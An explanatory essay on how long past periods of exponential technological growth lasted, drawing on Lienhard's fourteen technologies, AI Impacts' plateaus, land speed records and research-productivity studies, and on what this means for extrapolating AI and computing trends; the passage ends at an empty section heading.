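# How Long Periods of Rapid Technological Growth Last, and What That Means for Extrapolating AI and Computing Trends

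## The argument and the terms it uses

For about a century before 1850, the share of fuel heat that steam engines turned into useful work doubled roughly every 23 years. The record height of liquid-fuelled rockets doubled far faster, about every three years, but only for the three decades or so before 1957. Both doubling times follow from growth rates that John Lienhard, a mechanical engineer, worked out from historical records. His paper *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s* (Lienhard, 1979) found steady percentage growth in each case.

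Forecasters have long tried to use such regularities. In the early 1950s the US Air Force needed decades to design, approve and deliver a new type of plane, and it was among the first to plot past progress systematically and carry the curves forward, according to The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*. The method is now known as trend extrapolation. As Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, describe it, the forecaster finds the line or curve that best fits the historical data and then extends it into the future. Many forecasts about AI and computing work this way, and the unequal lengths of past growth periods are the basis of an argument against trusting them too far:

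1. Every period of exponential growth in a technology ends.
2. Such periods have differed greatly in length.
3. While one is under way, neither the shape of its curve nor its age fixes when it will end.
4. The present trends in AI and computing are such periods.

If all four hold, a forecast that growth will continue unbroken to a distant date, or that it is about to stop, needs some reason beyond the trend itself.

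The conclusion is about what a forecaster has to supply, and it is compatible with AI progress lasting another two years or another fifty. The argument depends mostly on how much the lengths of past growth periods vary. If they had all lasted about fifty years, a forecaster could subtract a trend's age from fifty to estimate how many years it had left. The most contestable word is "fixes", because a trend's age, or a slight bend in its curve, might shift the odds without settling a date. People who accept everything else on the list can still disagree about how far the odds move.

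Parts of the argument are decades old. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, argued that the growth of science itself must end. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965), he reported that counts of papers and scientists had doubled every 10 to 15 years since Newton's time, growing almost a million-fold over nearly 300 years. He thought this run was ending because growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had fallen further and further short of the old rate since about 1950. Price calculated that growth normally takes about three doubling times to go from unconstrained to saturated, whatever the ceiling, so he expected a virtual breakdown 30 to 45 years after 1950.

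World totals did not follow that path. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *Big Science*, describe the exponential growth of science as virtually uninterrupted for decades, with the literature doubling every 12 years. Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim, in an article that Digital Scholarship excerpts, also find that publications are still growing exponentially, contrary to Price's prediction. Price's 1965 paper, however, also expected developing countries to keep the world total growing at its usual pace while the leading countries stalled. He made the bolder prediction in *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, whose foreword, by Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield, stresses the inevitable saturation of science. Three centuries of data and an apparent slowdown were not enough to predict when the worldwide trend would end.

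Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder after whom Moore's law is named, gave a conference talk in 2003 titled *No Exponential is Forever*. He said that no physical quantity can keep changing exponentially forever (Moore, 2003, *Keynote Transcript*). He also admitted that he had twice predicted the end of chip miniaturisation too early. He had first thought that chipmakers would never print lines much finer than one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre), and later that the limit would be about a quarter of a micron. By the time of the talk, the industry was mass-producing chips at 90 nanometres, less than a tenth of a micron.

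Neither Price nor Moore drew conclusions from how much growth periods have varied in length. Doing so requires collections of cases like Lienhard's, but Lienhard used his to study how fast technologies improve.

### Exponential growth, S-curves and ceilings

A measure grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double, is then constant. If it starts at x₀ and doubles every D years, its value after t years is x₀ · 2^(t/D). D is approximately 70 divided by the yearly percentage, so a measure that grows 7% a year doubles about every ten years. A growth period is a stretch of years when one measure of a technology rises at a roughly constant percentage rate.

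The textbook chapter *Exponential Growth* illustrates this with a town of 100 people in 1900 whose population doubles every ten years. By 2000 it would have more than 100,000 inhabitants, and by 2160 it would match the world's present population.

If the town's valley has room for only 100,000 people, that number is the ceiling, the highest value the measure can reach. In the simplest model, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the room left. The town grows at half its original rate when it reaches half the ceiling, and at a tenth of its original rate when it reaches nine-tenths. The result is an S-curve, or logistic curve, which starts nearly exponential, slows, and levels off.

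| Year | Population with no ceiling | Population with a ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 100 | 100 |
| 1950 | 3,200 | 3,100 |
| 1970 | 12,800 | 11,400 |
| 2000 | 102,400 | 50,600 |
| 2020 | 409,600 | 80,400 |
| 2040 | 1,638,400 | 94,300 |

After fifty years the two towns differ by 3%, a gap that ordinary counting errors could hide. The town with a ceiling reaches its inflection point, at half that ceiling, around 2000. The number of people it adds each year rises until then and falls afterwards. According to *Technological forecasting*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, an exponential curve is indistinguishable from the early stages of a logistic one, so anyone who extrapolates has to consider all the mechanisms that might limit the growth.

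Headroom is the distance to the ceiling, counted in doublings. The town starts with about ten. A valley ten times as large would add only 3.3 more and delay the inflection point by about 33 years. For a measure that doubles every six months, the same tenfold error about the ceiling would shift the date by only 20 months. The same proportional error about the ceiling therefore shifts a forecast by fewer years when the trend is faster.

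Charts of exponential growth usually have a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. An S-curve starts as a straight line and bends towards the horizontal. The scale makes long trends easy to read, but it also makes severe downturns look small. Moore pointed to small dips in his chart of semiconductor revenue and recalled that Intel had to cut a third of its workforce in 1974 and again in 1984–85.

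### Performance, cheapness, number in use and money spent

A statement that a technology "is growing exponentially" can refer to its performance (how well it does its job), its cheapness (how much of it a dollar buys), the number in use, or the money people spend on it. Each has its own kind of limit. The number in use cannot pass the number of possible users, and adoption slows as fewer people remain without the technology, which is close to the mechanism that produces a logistic curve. Limits on performance come mostly from physics and materials, and Moore's two bad guesses about line width suggest that these limits are hard to predict, even for an expert.

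Moore's talk contains figures for all four in one industry, semiconductors. Over 35 years, the industry's revenue grew 80-fold, or about 14% a year, and the number of transistors shipped each year grew about 300-million-fold. The average price of a transistor, calculated as revenue divided by transistors shipped, fell from about a dollar to about one five-millionth of a dollar. Processor performance rose about 50% a year from the first microprocessor in 1971 onward, doubling about every 20 months.

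By 2003 the four measures had begun to diverge. Revenue had been flat for a few years, and growth in the number of transistors was, in Moore's words, "gradually falling off". Processor performance showed no sign of slowing and had, if anything, sped up. Moore added that recessions in his industry are always recessions of price, in which demand for units holds fairly steady, so revenue can stop growing for a while as output carries on. The few flat years show that a stall in one of the four measures is poor evidence of a stall in the others, though they don't prove that revenue growth had ended for good.

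METR, an AI evaluation organisation, uses the time horizon to measure AI performance. The time horizon is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need to do the task. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations developers use to train a model. It is an input rather than a result, and it can rise because developers spend more, because chips get cheaper, or both.

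### Devices, functions and succession

The length of a growth period also depends on whether the observer follows a device or a function. A device is one design, such as the propeller aircraft or the mechanical clock. A function is the job that successive designs do, such as flying fast or keeping time. Succession occurs when a device stops improving and a new one continues the growth of the function. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the airspeed record to three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits.

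Lienhard drew a similar distinction between technologies that inventors have "replaced" and those they have "completed". He counts a technology as replaced when a new development changes the character of the device, as electrical timekeeping did to the mechanical clock. The mechanical clock's record of growing accuracy stops in the 1920s, but electrical and atomic clocks became far more accurate. He counts a technology as complete when further inventions can no longer improve it. His example is the thermal efficiency of the steam power plant, which the laws of thermodynamics and the strength of materials had come to limit. His general finding was that a technology improves exponentially until it is replaced or completed, as long as people still want the improvement and only human ingenuity limits it.

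Rapid growth can also end because people no longer want the improvement. In 1979, Lienhard doubted that much motivation remained to raise air speeds, because starting, stopping and turning had come to determine how quickly a traveller arrives. Aircraft designers could then stop pursuing speed before they reached a physical limit. Even when a newer device replaces an older one, the older one can keep improving. Aircraft overtook ground vehicles after the First World War, but the land speed record kept rising at its old rate.

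A growth period can count as long or short depending on whether one tracks a device or the function it performs, and this affects what the period implies for AI. For example, growth ended in the 1920s for the mechanical clock but continued for timekeeping. Both readings are legitimate, but a forecaster who uses the lengths of past growth periods for devices to predict how long growth in a function will last, or the reverse, is comparing unlike things.

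### What forecasters assume in the meantime

People who agree that every exponential ends still start from different assumptions about a current trend. Some assume by default that it will continue until something breaks it. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil, a well-known advocate of this approach, counts on succession, in which a new device takes over whenever an old one stalls. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann objected that such forecasters extend Moore's law indefinitely, although the engineers who work by it have never denied that it will meet physical limits. He also objected to their extending the curve to other fields. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain interface, and four years later they could send 40. From this, some projected communication at the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann complained that the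 projection ignored the critical limit, which is the great concentration a user needs to send each bit.

Other writers expect growth to level off. The physicist Theodore Modis holds that growth that first looks exponential turns out in countless cases to follow an S-curve, according to Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010). An older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, applies the idea to AI. Its author expected limits on computing power, algorithms, data, experiments and the predictability of the world to take hold at about the level of human knowledge, give or take a factor of ten. The author reasoned that one constraint is enough to stop exponential growth, so claiming that AI will grow exponentially amounts to claiming that there are no constraints. That is true of endless growth, but a forecast of ten more years requires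 only that the constraints be more than ten years away. One commenter accepted the S-curve but expected it to level off far above human ability. They disagreed about how much growth was left, and Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* also treats the number of doublings remaining as the open question.

The remaining approach is to model the inputs by identifying what feeds a trend and how long each supply can keep growing. Moore gave a small example when answering a question after his talk. He had once plotted his industry's revenue alongside gross world product, and the two lines met in 2017, when the industry would have been the entire economy. That could not happen, so revenue growth had to slow before then unless the world economy sped up. The calculation gave a latest possible date for the slowdown in revenue, one of the four curves, but no date for a slowdown in performance.

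## How long past periods of growth have lasted

Two collections of historical cases bear most directly on the claim that growth periods have differed greatly in length. Lienhard's 1979 paper covers fourteen technologies. *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) lists eleven series and comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI. The typical growth period is about four times as long in Lienhard's collection as in AI Impacts' list, and much of that gap comes from how each compiler decided that growth had stopped.

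### Lienhard's fourteen technologies

Lienhard included a technology only if it was too complex for a few inventions to complete. The improvement also had to be measurable, clearly wanted by technologists, and limited only by ingenuity and supporting technologies. He excluded size for its own sake, such as the height of buildings, the span of bridges and the capacity of turbines. He included the depth of wells because drillers wanted oil, but excluded the depth that divers reach with only breathing gear because the human body sets that limit.

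He worked out five cases himself and took four from the *Guinness Book of World Records*, four from curves that Starr and Rudman had published in 1973, and one from an article on microelectronics. For each case he gave a time constant, the number of years the measure takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.72). Multiplying the time constant by 0.693 gives the doubling time, and dividing the length of the record by the doubling time gives the number of doublings.

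| Technology and measure | Years covered | Length (years) | Time constant (years) | Doublings | Status in 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks, accuracy | 1400–1920 | 520 | 45.1 | 17 | Ended (replacement) |
| Steam power, thermal efficiency | 1742–1850 | 108 | 32.6 | 5 | Ended (completion) |
| Land transport, speed | 1803–1965 | 162 | 48.5 | 5 | Data stop |
| Refrigeration, coldness | 1860–1936 | 76 | 9.8 | 11 | Ended (replacement) |
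| Air transport, speed | 1884–1967 | 83 | 13 | 9 | Data stop |
| Well drilling, depth | 1841–1962 | 121 | 32.5 | 5 | Data stop |
| Diving vehicles, depth | 1865–1960 | 95 | 24.2 | 6 | Data stop |
| Flight with people aboard, height | 1792–1961 | 169 | 31.0 | 8 | Ended (replacement) |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets, height | 1926–57 | 31 | 4.5 | 10 | Data stop |
| Incandescent light, lumens per watt | 1880–1960 | 80 | 16.1 | 7 | Data stop |
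| Radio, broadcast frequency | 1896–1960 | 64 | 3.1 | 30 | Data stop |
| Particle accelerators, energy | 1930–60 | 30 | 2.6 | 17 | Data stop |
| Computers, bits per addition time | 1945–70 | 25 | 1.1 | 33 | Data stop |
| Printed circuits, components per circuit | 1959–76 | 17 | 1.4 | 18 | Data stop |

The records range from 17 to 520 years, with a median of about 80. They vary less when measured in doublings, from about 5 to 33, but still far too much for a forecaster to treat any one number of doublings as normal.

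According to Lienhard, only four of these growth periods had clearly ended when he wrote. Two were the periods for the steam engine and the mechanical clock. The other two ended when magnetic cooling replaced older refrigeration methods after 1933 and when orbital vehicles took over carrying people higher. For the remaining ten, the data stop without a clear end to growth, so the recorded lengths are minimums. These ten include all five records shorter than 70 years (radio, accelerators, rockets, computers and printed circuits), so the table gives no reason to think that modern growth periods are short. The completed periods alone show that lengths do vary, since growth lasted 76 years for refrigeration, 108 for steam engines and 520 for clocks.

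The length of the fourth finished case, growth in the greatest height a person had reached, is less clear. Lienhard's table covers 169 years, but in his text he dates the growth from 1923 to 1957, which is 34 years. In 1783 balloonists in Paris went from 84 feet to 9,000 feet within seven weeks, and then people could do little better for about a century and a half, until fliers had breathing equipment. The dates in the table include most of that pause, while those in the text leave it out. Lienhard also gives two sets of dates for wells, diving vehicles and rockets, though these differ by no more than 20 years.

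The 520-year record of clock accuracy, which looks like the best evidence for long, steady growth, consists of about a dozen measurements and estimates, and the earliest are historians' speculation. One clock from 1758 ran for almost ten days before it was a second out. The next clock in Lienhard's data that was more accurate dates from 1877, and the Greenwich Observatory's 1850 clock was less accurate. Lienhard concluded that eighteenth-century clockmakers were ahead of the trend and that later clocks fell back to it. That is fair for estimating an average rate over five centuries, but the data also show a plateau of 119 years, unless his sources missed better clocks from that period.

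### Plateaus in eleven series

AI Impacts looked for pauses of this kind in data series from Devendra Sahal's 1981 book *Patterns of Technological Innovation* and from its own earlier work. Its researchers judged by eye where progress had stopped, without statistical analysis. They counted 23 periods of progress, which lasted from 5 to 78 years and averaged 20, and 18 plateaus, which lasted from 5 to 53 years and averaged 21.

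The highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance rose for 78 years, from 1910 to 1988. The data-carrying capacity of optical fibre stalled for five years after 1985. Some periods of growth stopped abruptly. Lasers raised the record for light intensity by a factor of ten billion in 16 years, and then the record did not change for 19 years. The fuel efficiency of farm tractors stopped improving in 1940 and had not resumed improving when the series ended in 1970. Still, the eleven series contain 23 periods of progress, so growth must have resumed after about a dozen of the 18 plateaus.

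The count of 18 is slightly too high because it includes two stretches in the particle-accelerator series when, by AI Impacts' own description, progress slowed but never stopped.

Steam power appears in both collections and shows how much the length of a growth period depends on how its end is defined. Lienhard ended the period around 1850, when efficiency began rising more slowly than before, although the engines in his data still went from about 14% in 1843 to about 27% in 1902. AI Impacts used a later series, the average efficiency of steam-powered plants from 1920, and found progress until 1933 and then, with two five-year breaks, until 1960. Lienhard counts growth as over once it drops below the established rate, while AI Impacts waits until the curve goes flat. But AI Impacts counts a five-year pause as a plateau, and Lienhard would draw his line through it.

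Lienhard's way of marking the end fits the idea of a growth period better, because efficiency that takes 60 years to double is no longer on a 23-year doubling trend, even if it has not reached a plateau. But a constant average rate can hide a long pause, as it does for clocks, and AI Impacts' method is more informative there.

### The land speed record

Lienhard drew a single line for land speed, from a steam car that reached 17 mph in 1803, through a century of railway engines, to a jet car that passed 600 mph in 1965. On that line, speed doubled about every 34 years for 162 years. AI Impacts looked at the land speed record from 1898 onward and found that it did not rise for 12 years from 1909, 24 years from 1939 and 27 years from 1970. Those pauses take up 63 of the 99 years to 1997, and the remaining periods of progress lasted 11, 18 and 7 years.

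There was some progress during each of the three pauses. According to the enthusiast's table *land speed racing absolute records*, two American drivers ran at about 150 and 156 mph in Florida in 1919 and 1920, when the best official two-way run was 124 mph. Neither made the second run in the opposite direction that international rules required to cancel out the wind, so the first pause may have had as much to do with the rules as with engineering. In the middle of the second pause, in 1947, John Cobb set a record that stood until the duel of 1963–65 described by Lobner in *Farewell, Craig Breedlove!*, when Breedlove became the first driver to set records above 400, 500 and 600 mph. During the third, a British jet car raised the record slightly in 1983. AI Impacts treated gains this small as no progress, which is reasonable for a chart read by eye, but someone else could have read the chart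 differently.

The choice of curve matters too. AI Impacts' earlier study, *Historic trends in land speed records*, divided the same history into several straight-line trends. It found that the record rose by 1.8 mph a year just before jet cars took over in 1964 and by 164 mph a year just after. When the study fitted one straight line to all the records, none was more than ten years ahead of the trend.

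With AI Impacts' dates for the plateaus, the length of the growth period depends almost entirely on how long a pause has to last before it counts as an end:

| Shortest pause that counts as an end | Growth periods found from 1898 to 1997 |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 1898–1909, 1921–39 and 1963–70 (11, 18 and 7 years) |
| 20 years | 1898–1939 and 1963–70 (41 and 7 years) |
| 25 years | 1898–1970 (72 years) |
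| 30 years | 1898–1997 (99 years) |

Under the most lenient of these rules, the growth period has technically not ended. AP's *Britain’s Andy Green sets another speed record* (2026) confirms that the outright land speed record is still the 763 mph Green reached in 1997. The current pause has therefore lasted 29 years, already longer than any of the three pauses AI Impacts listed.

It probably makes more sense to compare a pause with the measure's doubling time than with a fixed number of years. A 12-year pause sets back a measure that doubles every 34 years by about a third of a doubling, but it would set back one that doubles every year by twelve doublings. By that standard, Lienhard was right to continue his trend line through the first two pauses, because each was shorter than one doubling time and the record returned to the trend afterwards. It has not returned to the trend since 1970.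 At his rate, the 1970 record of 622 mph would have grown to about 2,000 mph by 2026, well over twice the actual figure. The growth period therefore ended around 1970, after about 165 years.

Lienhard could hardly have known this in 1979, when the record was only nine years old. He thought the curve might keep rising with capsules driven through vacuum tubes by linear motors. Even the figure of 165 years is less certain than it looks, because his data have no entry between a railway engine that reached 57 mph in 1839 and engines that reached 80 to 100 mph in 1878. That gap could include a pause as long as any in the twentieth century.

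### Small arms and particle accelerators

The longest trend in this section is for infantry weapons. In *Discovering a Regularity*, Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019) collected data on more than 120 mostly Western European and American weapons, from the longbow to the assault rifle, and reported steadily accelerating improvement from about 1200 to the present. As far as they knew, nobody had reported a longer trend for any technology.

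This trend does not appear in the projectile's kinetic energy, the weapon's range or its rate of fire, none of which followed a regular path over the centuries. Kott and colleagues therefore built a composite score, proportional to V^2.0 · D^2.35 · M^0.61 · R^0.39, where V is muzzle velocity, D effective range, M projectile mass and R rate of fire. They chose the exponents to make the score follow a regular curve as closely as possible, so some of the regularity is a product of the method. They acknowledged that such a score may not measure performance at all, and left the question for later research.

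The growth rate of the curve they preferred keeps rising, so it is also not, strictly speaking, a growth period. The curve implies about a 21-fold increase between 1200 and 1600 and an 18-fold increase in the century from 1915 to 2015. They tried a constant rate but rejected it because the score that came with it gave almost no weight to rate of fire, which gunmakers had worked hard to improve for centuries.

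When Kott and colleagues refitted the score using only the data that a forecaster would have had in 1800 or 1900, their preferred curve predicted later weapons with a smaller error than the four alternatives. But the scores for the early centuries are uneven. Their formula, applied to their figures for single weapons, gives a longbow of 1180 a score of about 29 and a hand-held gun of 1350 a score of about 5. The gun fired a much faster projectile, but only once every two minutes and to a third of the range. The study is decent evidence that a function can keep improving for centuries as one device replaces another, but only weak evidence that the improvement was steady for 800 years.

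Particle accelerators have a shorter record but a much better measure, the energy they give to a beam. They also show how a growth period can look shorter than it was because the data end too early. Lienhard's figures imply a 100,000-fold increase between 1930 and 1960. *Big and Small* (Ekers, 2010) reports a ten-billion-fold increase over the 60 years from 1930, so energy grew by another factor of 100,000 after Lienhard's data end. The growth period therefore lasted at least 60 years and 33 doublings, rather than the 30 years and 17 doublings in the 1979 table.

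Ekers explains that each type of particle accelerator improved exponentially until it reached its limit and a new type took over, so the overall trend was also exponential. He found a similar pattern in radio telescopes, whose sensitivity had grown 100,000-fold since 1940 as arrays of small dishes replaced huge single ones. Someone who tracked each type of machine separately would have found several short periods of growth instead of one long one.

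AI Impacts' account of accelerators is hard to reconcile with Ekers' account of steady growth. Its researchers saw a marked slowdown that began in 1960 and lasted 20 years, or about ten doubling times at the earlier pace. If that is right, Ekers' steady growth is an average of a slow period and a fast one, much like the clocks. The two accounts may also use different measures of energy, since physicists can express the energy of two colliding beams in more than one way. Nobody disputes that accelerator energy kept growing long after 1960.

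### How long adoption takes

Researchers have also measured how long technologies take to spread, which is easy to confuse with how long a period of growth in their performance lasts. Arnulf Grübler found that very different things spread along the same S-shaped path, including Cistercian monasteries. The mother house was founded in 1098, and some 740 others eventually followed. About 80% of them opened in the movement's first hundred years, and nearly half opened between 1125 and 1155.

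The length of a growth period is usually measured as the time it takes to go from 10% to 90% of the final level. By this measure, cars took 13 years to replace horses on American roads, according to slides from the US National Academies that draw on a 1999 article by Grübler and others. Postage stamps, which England introduced in 1840, took close to 50 years to spread to a sample of 37 other countries.

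The switch from horses to cars took 13 years, but the piston engine improved for far longer. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) reports figures showing that the engine power a dollar bought rose by about 7% a year from 1896 to 1971. That growth lasted at least 75 years, so anyone who used the 13-year switch to estimate its length would have been too low by a factor of nearly six.

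Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, argue that people start to adopt a new technology in large numbers once it performs as well as the old one. They compared how much music or video a dollar could deliver over the internet and by posting discs, and found that the point where the internet caught up was a useful guide to when internet use took off. On this account, performance may grow for years before widespread adoption begins.

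Adoption has also sped up. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, studied 31 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries and found that the lag before a country adopts a technology fell from 50 years in the period before 1950 to 15 years in the period after 2000. This is good evidence that technologies now reach new countries sooner, but it does not directly show whether their performance improves for a shorter time. The unfinished cases in Lienhard's table cannot settle that question either.

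### Lienhard's forecast of ever faster improvement

Lienhard made a prediction relevant to that question by extrapolating a trend of his own. Technologies that began before the 1830s all had time constants of around forty years. After that, newer technologies improved faster, and the time constant fell by a factor of e for every 36 years later that a technology began. If the pattern continued, he calculated, devices invented around 1979 should improve by a factor of e every eight months, or about 350% a year, and by a factor of five million in a decade.

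Later measurements do not support Lienhard. If he had been right, new technologies would be quickly approaching their ceilings, and growth periods might well be getting shorter. Benson and Magee report that the rates of improvement Magee's group measured in different fields range from 3.1% to 65% a year. The group's data cover 71 measures in 28 technological domains, each a set of devices that do one job using one body of knowledge. Even the top rate amounts to a 150-fold improvement in a decade, or about 670-fold if the growth compounds continuously, and both figures are thousands of times smaller than Lienhard's five million.

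This comparison is a little unfair to Lienhard, because his prediction was about new devices and some of those domains, such as piston engines, are much older than 1979. A broader survey supports his prediction slightly more. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) estimated rates for 1,757 domains, which together contain about 97% of US patents. They based each estimate on how central the domain's patents are in the patent citation network, a method their colleagues had tested on 30 domains with measured rates. The estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and skin treatment to 228.8% for a domain of network-management software.

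Lienhard expected new devices in general to improve by a factor of e in eight months. The fastest of the 1,757 domains, at the top of that range, would take between five and ten months, depending on how the growth compounds, but its rate is an estimate well beyond anything the group had measured. Lienhard's fit had looked very good, with a correlation of 0.92 over about 130 years, but it gave a poor forecast of how fast the next generation of technologies would improve.

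The way technologies got into his sample may explain part of the failure. A technology invented in 1950 had to improve very fast to produce an impressive curve by the 1970s, while one invented in 1800 could improve slowly and still qualify. The sample would therefore be missing recent technologies that improved slowly, which would make new technologies seem to improve faster than they did.

### Which cases reach the collections

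The same kind of selection affects the recorded lengths of growth periods. Fitting a growth rate takes decades of measurements, and people tend to keep measuring things that keep improving. Singh and colleagues note that the domains with measured rates cover less than 15% of US patents, and that hardly anyone has made such measurements in some large fields, including software and clinical medicine. A device that improved quickly for six years and then disappeared has little chance of appearing in these collections. Ekers concludes that fields that stopped growing exponentially have died out and those still active are all still growing, though he admits this is rather simplified. To the extent that he is right, a sample of active fields leaves out the growth periods that have ended.

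Lienhard's definitions have a similar effect. When progress stalls, a historian can nearly always say that the technology was complete, that interest had faded, or that physical limits prevented further improvement. Lienhard, for example, set aside the long pause in balloon flight as physically limited. These judgements may all be correct, but they make his rule of exponential improvement hard to refute and tend to leave the stalls out of the growth periods.

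AI Impacts' list of plateaus has the opposite bias, because its researchers gathered examples of progress stopping. The list cannot show what share of technologies stop improving, or how long growth usually lasts in those that don't. A broader AI Impacts survey is more useful here because its researchers were looking for sudden jumps in progress, not stops. They saw a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress at least once in 15 of 38 trends, which conflicts with Lienhard's claim that a technology's rate of improvement, once established, never changes. However, the count came from a quick look, and they called much of the data "at least somewhat unreliable".

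That survey also contains the longest pause of all, in the height of buildings. After the Egyptian pyramids, people built nothing taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. If we ignore pauses, however long, we could describe building height as a single period of growth lasting more than four millennia. Lienhard would have excluded building height as size for its own sake.

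Most of these series also include only record-breaking performances. Singh and colleagues defend this practice, arguing that the long-term trend of a whole technology should follow its records, and that the S-curves other researchers have found are short segments of a noisy exponential, often for one firm or component. Using records keeps mediocre products from obscuring the trend, but a record can never fall, so a series of records cannot show a technology getting worse. Ekers mentions the Antikythera mechanism, a geared device from around 80 BC that calculated the phases of the Moon and predicted eclipses. The technology behind it then disappeared for a millennium, which a chart of records would show as a flat line.

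Records also make it easy to overlook a pause that is still going on. The most recent land speed record was set in 1997, so the 29 years since then do not affect the slope of a line fitted to the records.

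## Why some periods of growth last longer than others

If a measure grows at a constant rate until it reaches its ceiling, the length of the growth period depends on how fast the measure doubles and on how many doublings fit between its starting value and the ceiling:

length of period = doubling time × log₂(ceiling ÷ starting value)

A period of growth lasts longer when the technology starts with more room to improve, measured in doublings, or when it improves more slowly. If two trends start with the same room, the faster one ends sooner. In Lienhard's table, clocks and particle accelerators both improved about 100,000-fold, or 17 doublings. Clock accuracy doubled every 31 years, so the improvement took 520 years, while accelerator energy doubled every 1.8 years and took 30 years.

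Technologies also differ in how much they can improve before reaching a limit, so a fast trend can still last a long time. The five fastest technologies in the table had already doubled 10 to 33 times by the end of the data, while most of the slow ones, such as land transport, steam engines and wells, had doubled only 5 to 8 times. A trend's speed therefore helps little in predicting when it will end without some idea of the limit.

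### The steam engine and its ceiling

On Lienhard's fitted line, steam engines turned 0.57% of their fuel's heat into work in 1742, and that share doubled about every 22.6 years. At that rate, it would reach 14% after 4.6 doublings (log₂(14 ÷ 0.57)), or about 104 years. That would be in 1846, close to the flattening that Lienhard dates to about 1850.

The match is less impressive than it looks. The figure of 14% is what the best engine in Lienhard's data achieved in 1843, and his next entry is for 1902, so the date of the flattening falls in a 59-year gap. A forecaster in 1742 would also have needed to know that growth would leave the line at 14%. Other stopping points give other dates:

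| Efficiency at which growth stops | Doublings from 0.57% | Years of growth | End of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% (best engine of 1843) | 4.6 | 104 | 1846 |
| 27% (best engine of 1902) | 5.6 | 126 | 1868 |
| 40% | 6.1 | 139 | 1881 |
| 100% | 7.5 | 168 | 1910 |

The trend had to end by about 1910, because no engine can turn more than 100% of its heat into work. The second law of thermodynamics sets a lower limit, capping the efficiency of a heat engine at 1 − (T_cold ÷ T_hot), with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. With steam at 180°C and a condenser at 40°C, the cap is 31%. With steam at 540°C it is about 62%, but the boiler then has to withstand much hotter steam at high pressure. Better metals make this possible, but they raise the cap only slowly. This is why Lienhard could attribute the flattening to both thermodynamics and materials.

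Efficiency later passed 25%, so growth slowed while efficiency was still well below its final ceiling, as it would on an S-curve. If the ceiling was 40%, a logistic curve with Lienhard's starting value and initial growth rate would have lost about a third of its growth rate by the time it reached 14% efficiency, and it would reach 26.5% in 1902. The best engine of that year managed 26.8%, while Lienhard's exponential line would have reached 77%. The close fit in 1902 is weak evidence for this particular curve, because 40% is a convenient assumption and the curve gives less than 10% in 1843, when the best engine was at 14%. But any ceiling that slows growth gradually will make the simple formula overestimate how long growth stays on trend.

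### Research effort that has to keep growing

The formula takes the growth rate as given, but sustaining that rate may require more research every year. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) expressed growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the percentage growth that each researcher contributes. Their best-known case is the number of transistors on a chip, which they assumed grew by a constant 35% a year. To estimate the number of researchers, they divided the research spending of about 40 chip firms and equipment makers by the wage of highly skilled workers. By 2014, the industry needed 18 times as many researchers as in 1971 to achieve the same percentage growth, which means research productivity had halved about every ten years.

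The figure of 18 depends on whose spending counts, though research increased in every version of the calculation. Counting only the part of each firm's research that its patents suggest was about semiconductors gives an 8-fold increase, and a broader definition gives 26-fold. For Intel alone the increase is 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that number mostly reflects Intel's own growth.

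If the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level and research productivity had still fallen as it did, transistor counts would have been growing by only about 2% a year by 2014. This estimate probably exaggerates the slowdown. Bloom and colleagues suspect that productivity fell so quickly partly because research effort was rising so sharply, and a smaller effort would have used up the easy ideas more slowly. Even so, growth would have slowed for lack of researchers, regardless of how far chips were from their physical limits.

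Growth can also end because an input runs out. Suppose an industry employs 1% of the researchers it could ever hire and has to double its research effort every ten years to keep growing. It will run out of researchers after 6.6 doublings, or 66 years, even if its product could still improve much further. Money and electric power limit AI in the same way.

Farming shows a similar pattern. Yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat in the United States roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. From 1969 to 2009, research on better seed rose 23-fold for maize and soybeans and 6-fold for wheat. The increases are much smaller when Bloom and colleagues include research on pesticides and other crop protection, and by that measure research productivity for cotton rose. Falling research productivity is common, but productivity can rise for a while first, as it did in cancer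 research until the mid-1980s.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the usual interpretation of these findings. They tracked patents at all US firms over 45 years and found that firms now get more patents for each unit of research. However, firms' average growth has declined, after allowing for growth in their patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

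Much of this disagreement is about what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth, and they concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Their definition is the useful one for estimating how long a growth period can last, because extra patents help sustain 35% annual growth only if they make chips better.

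### Waiting for the next design

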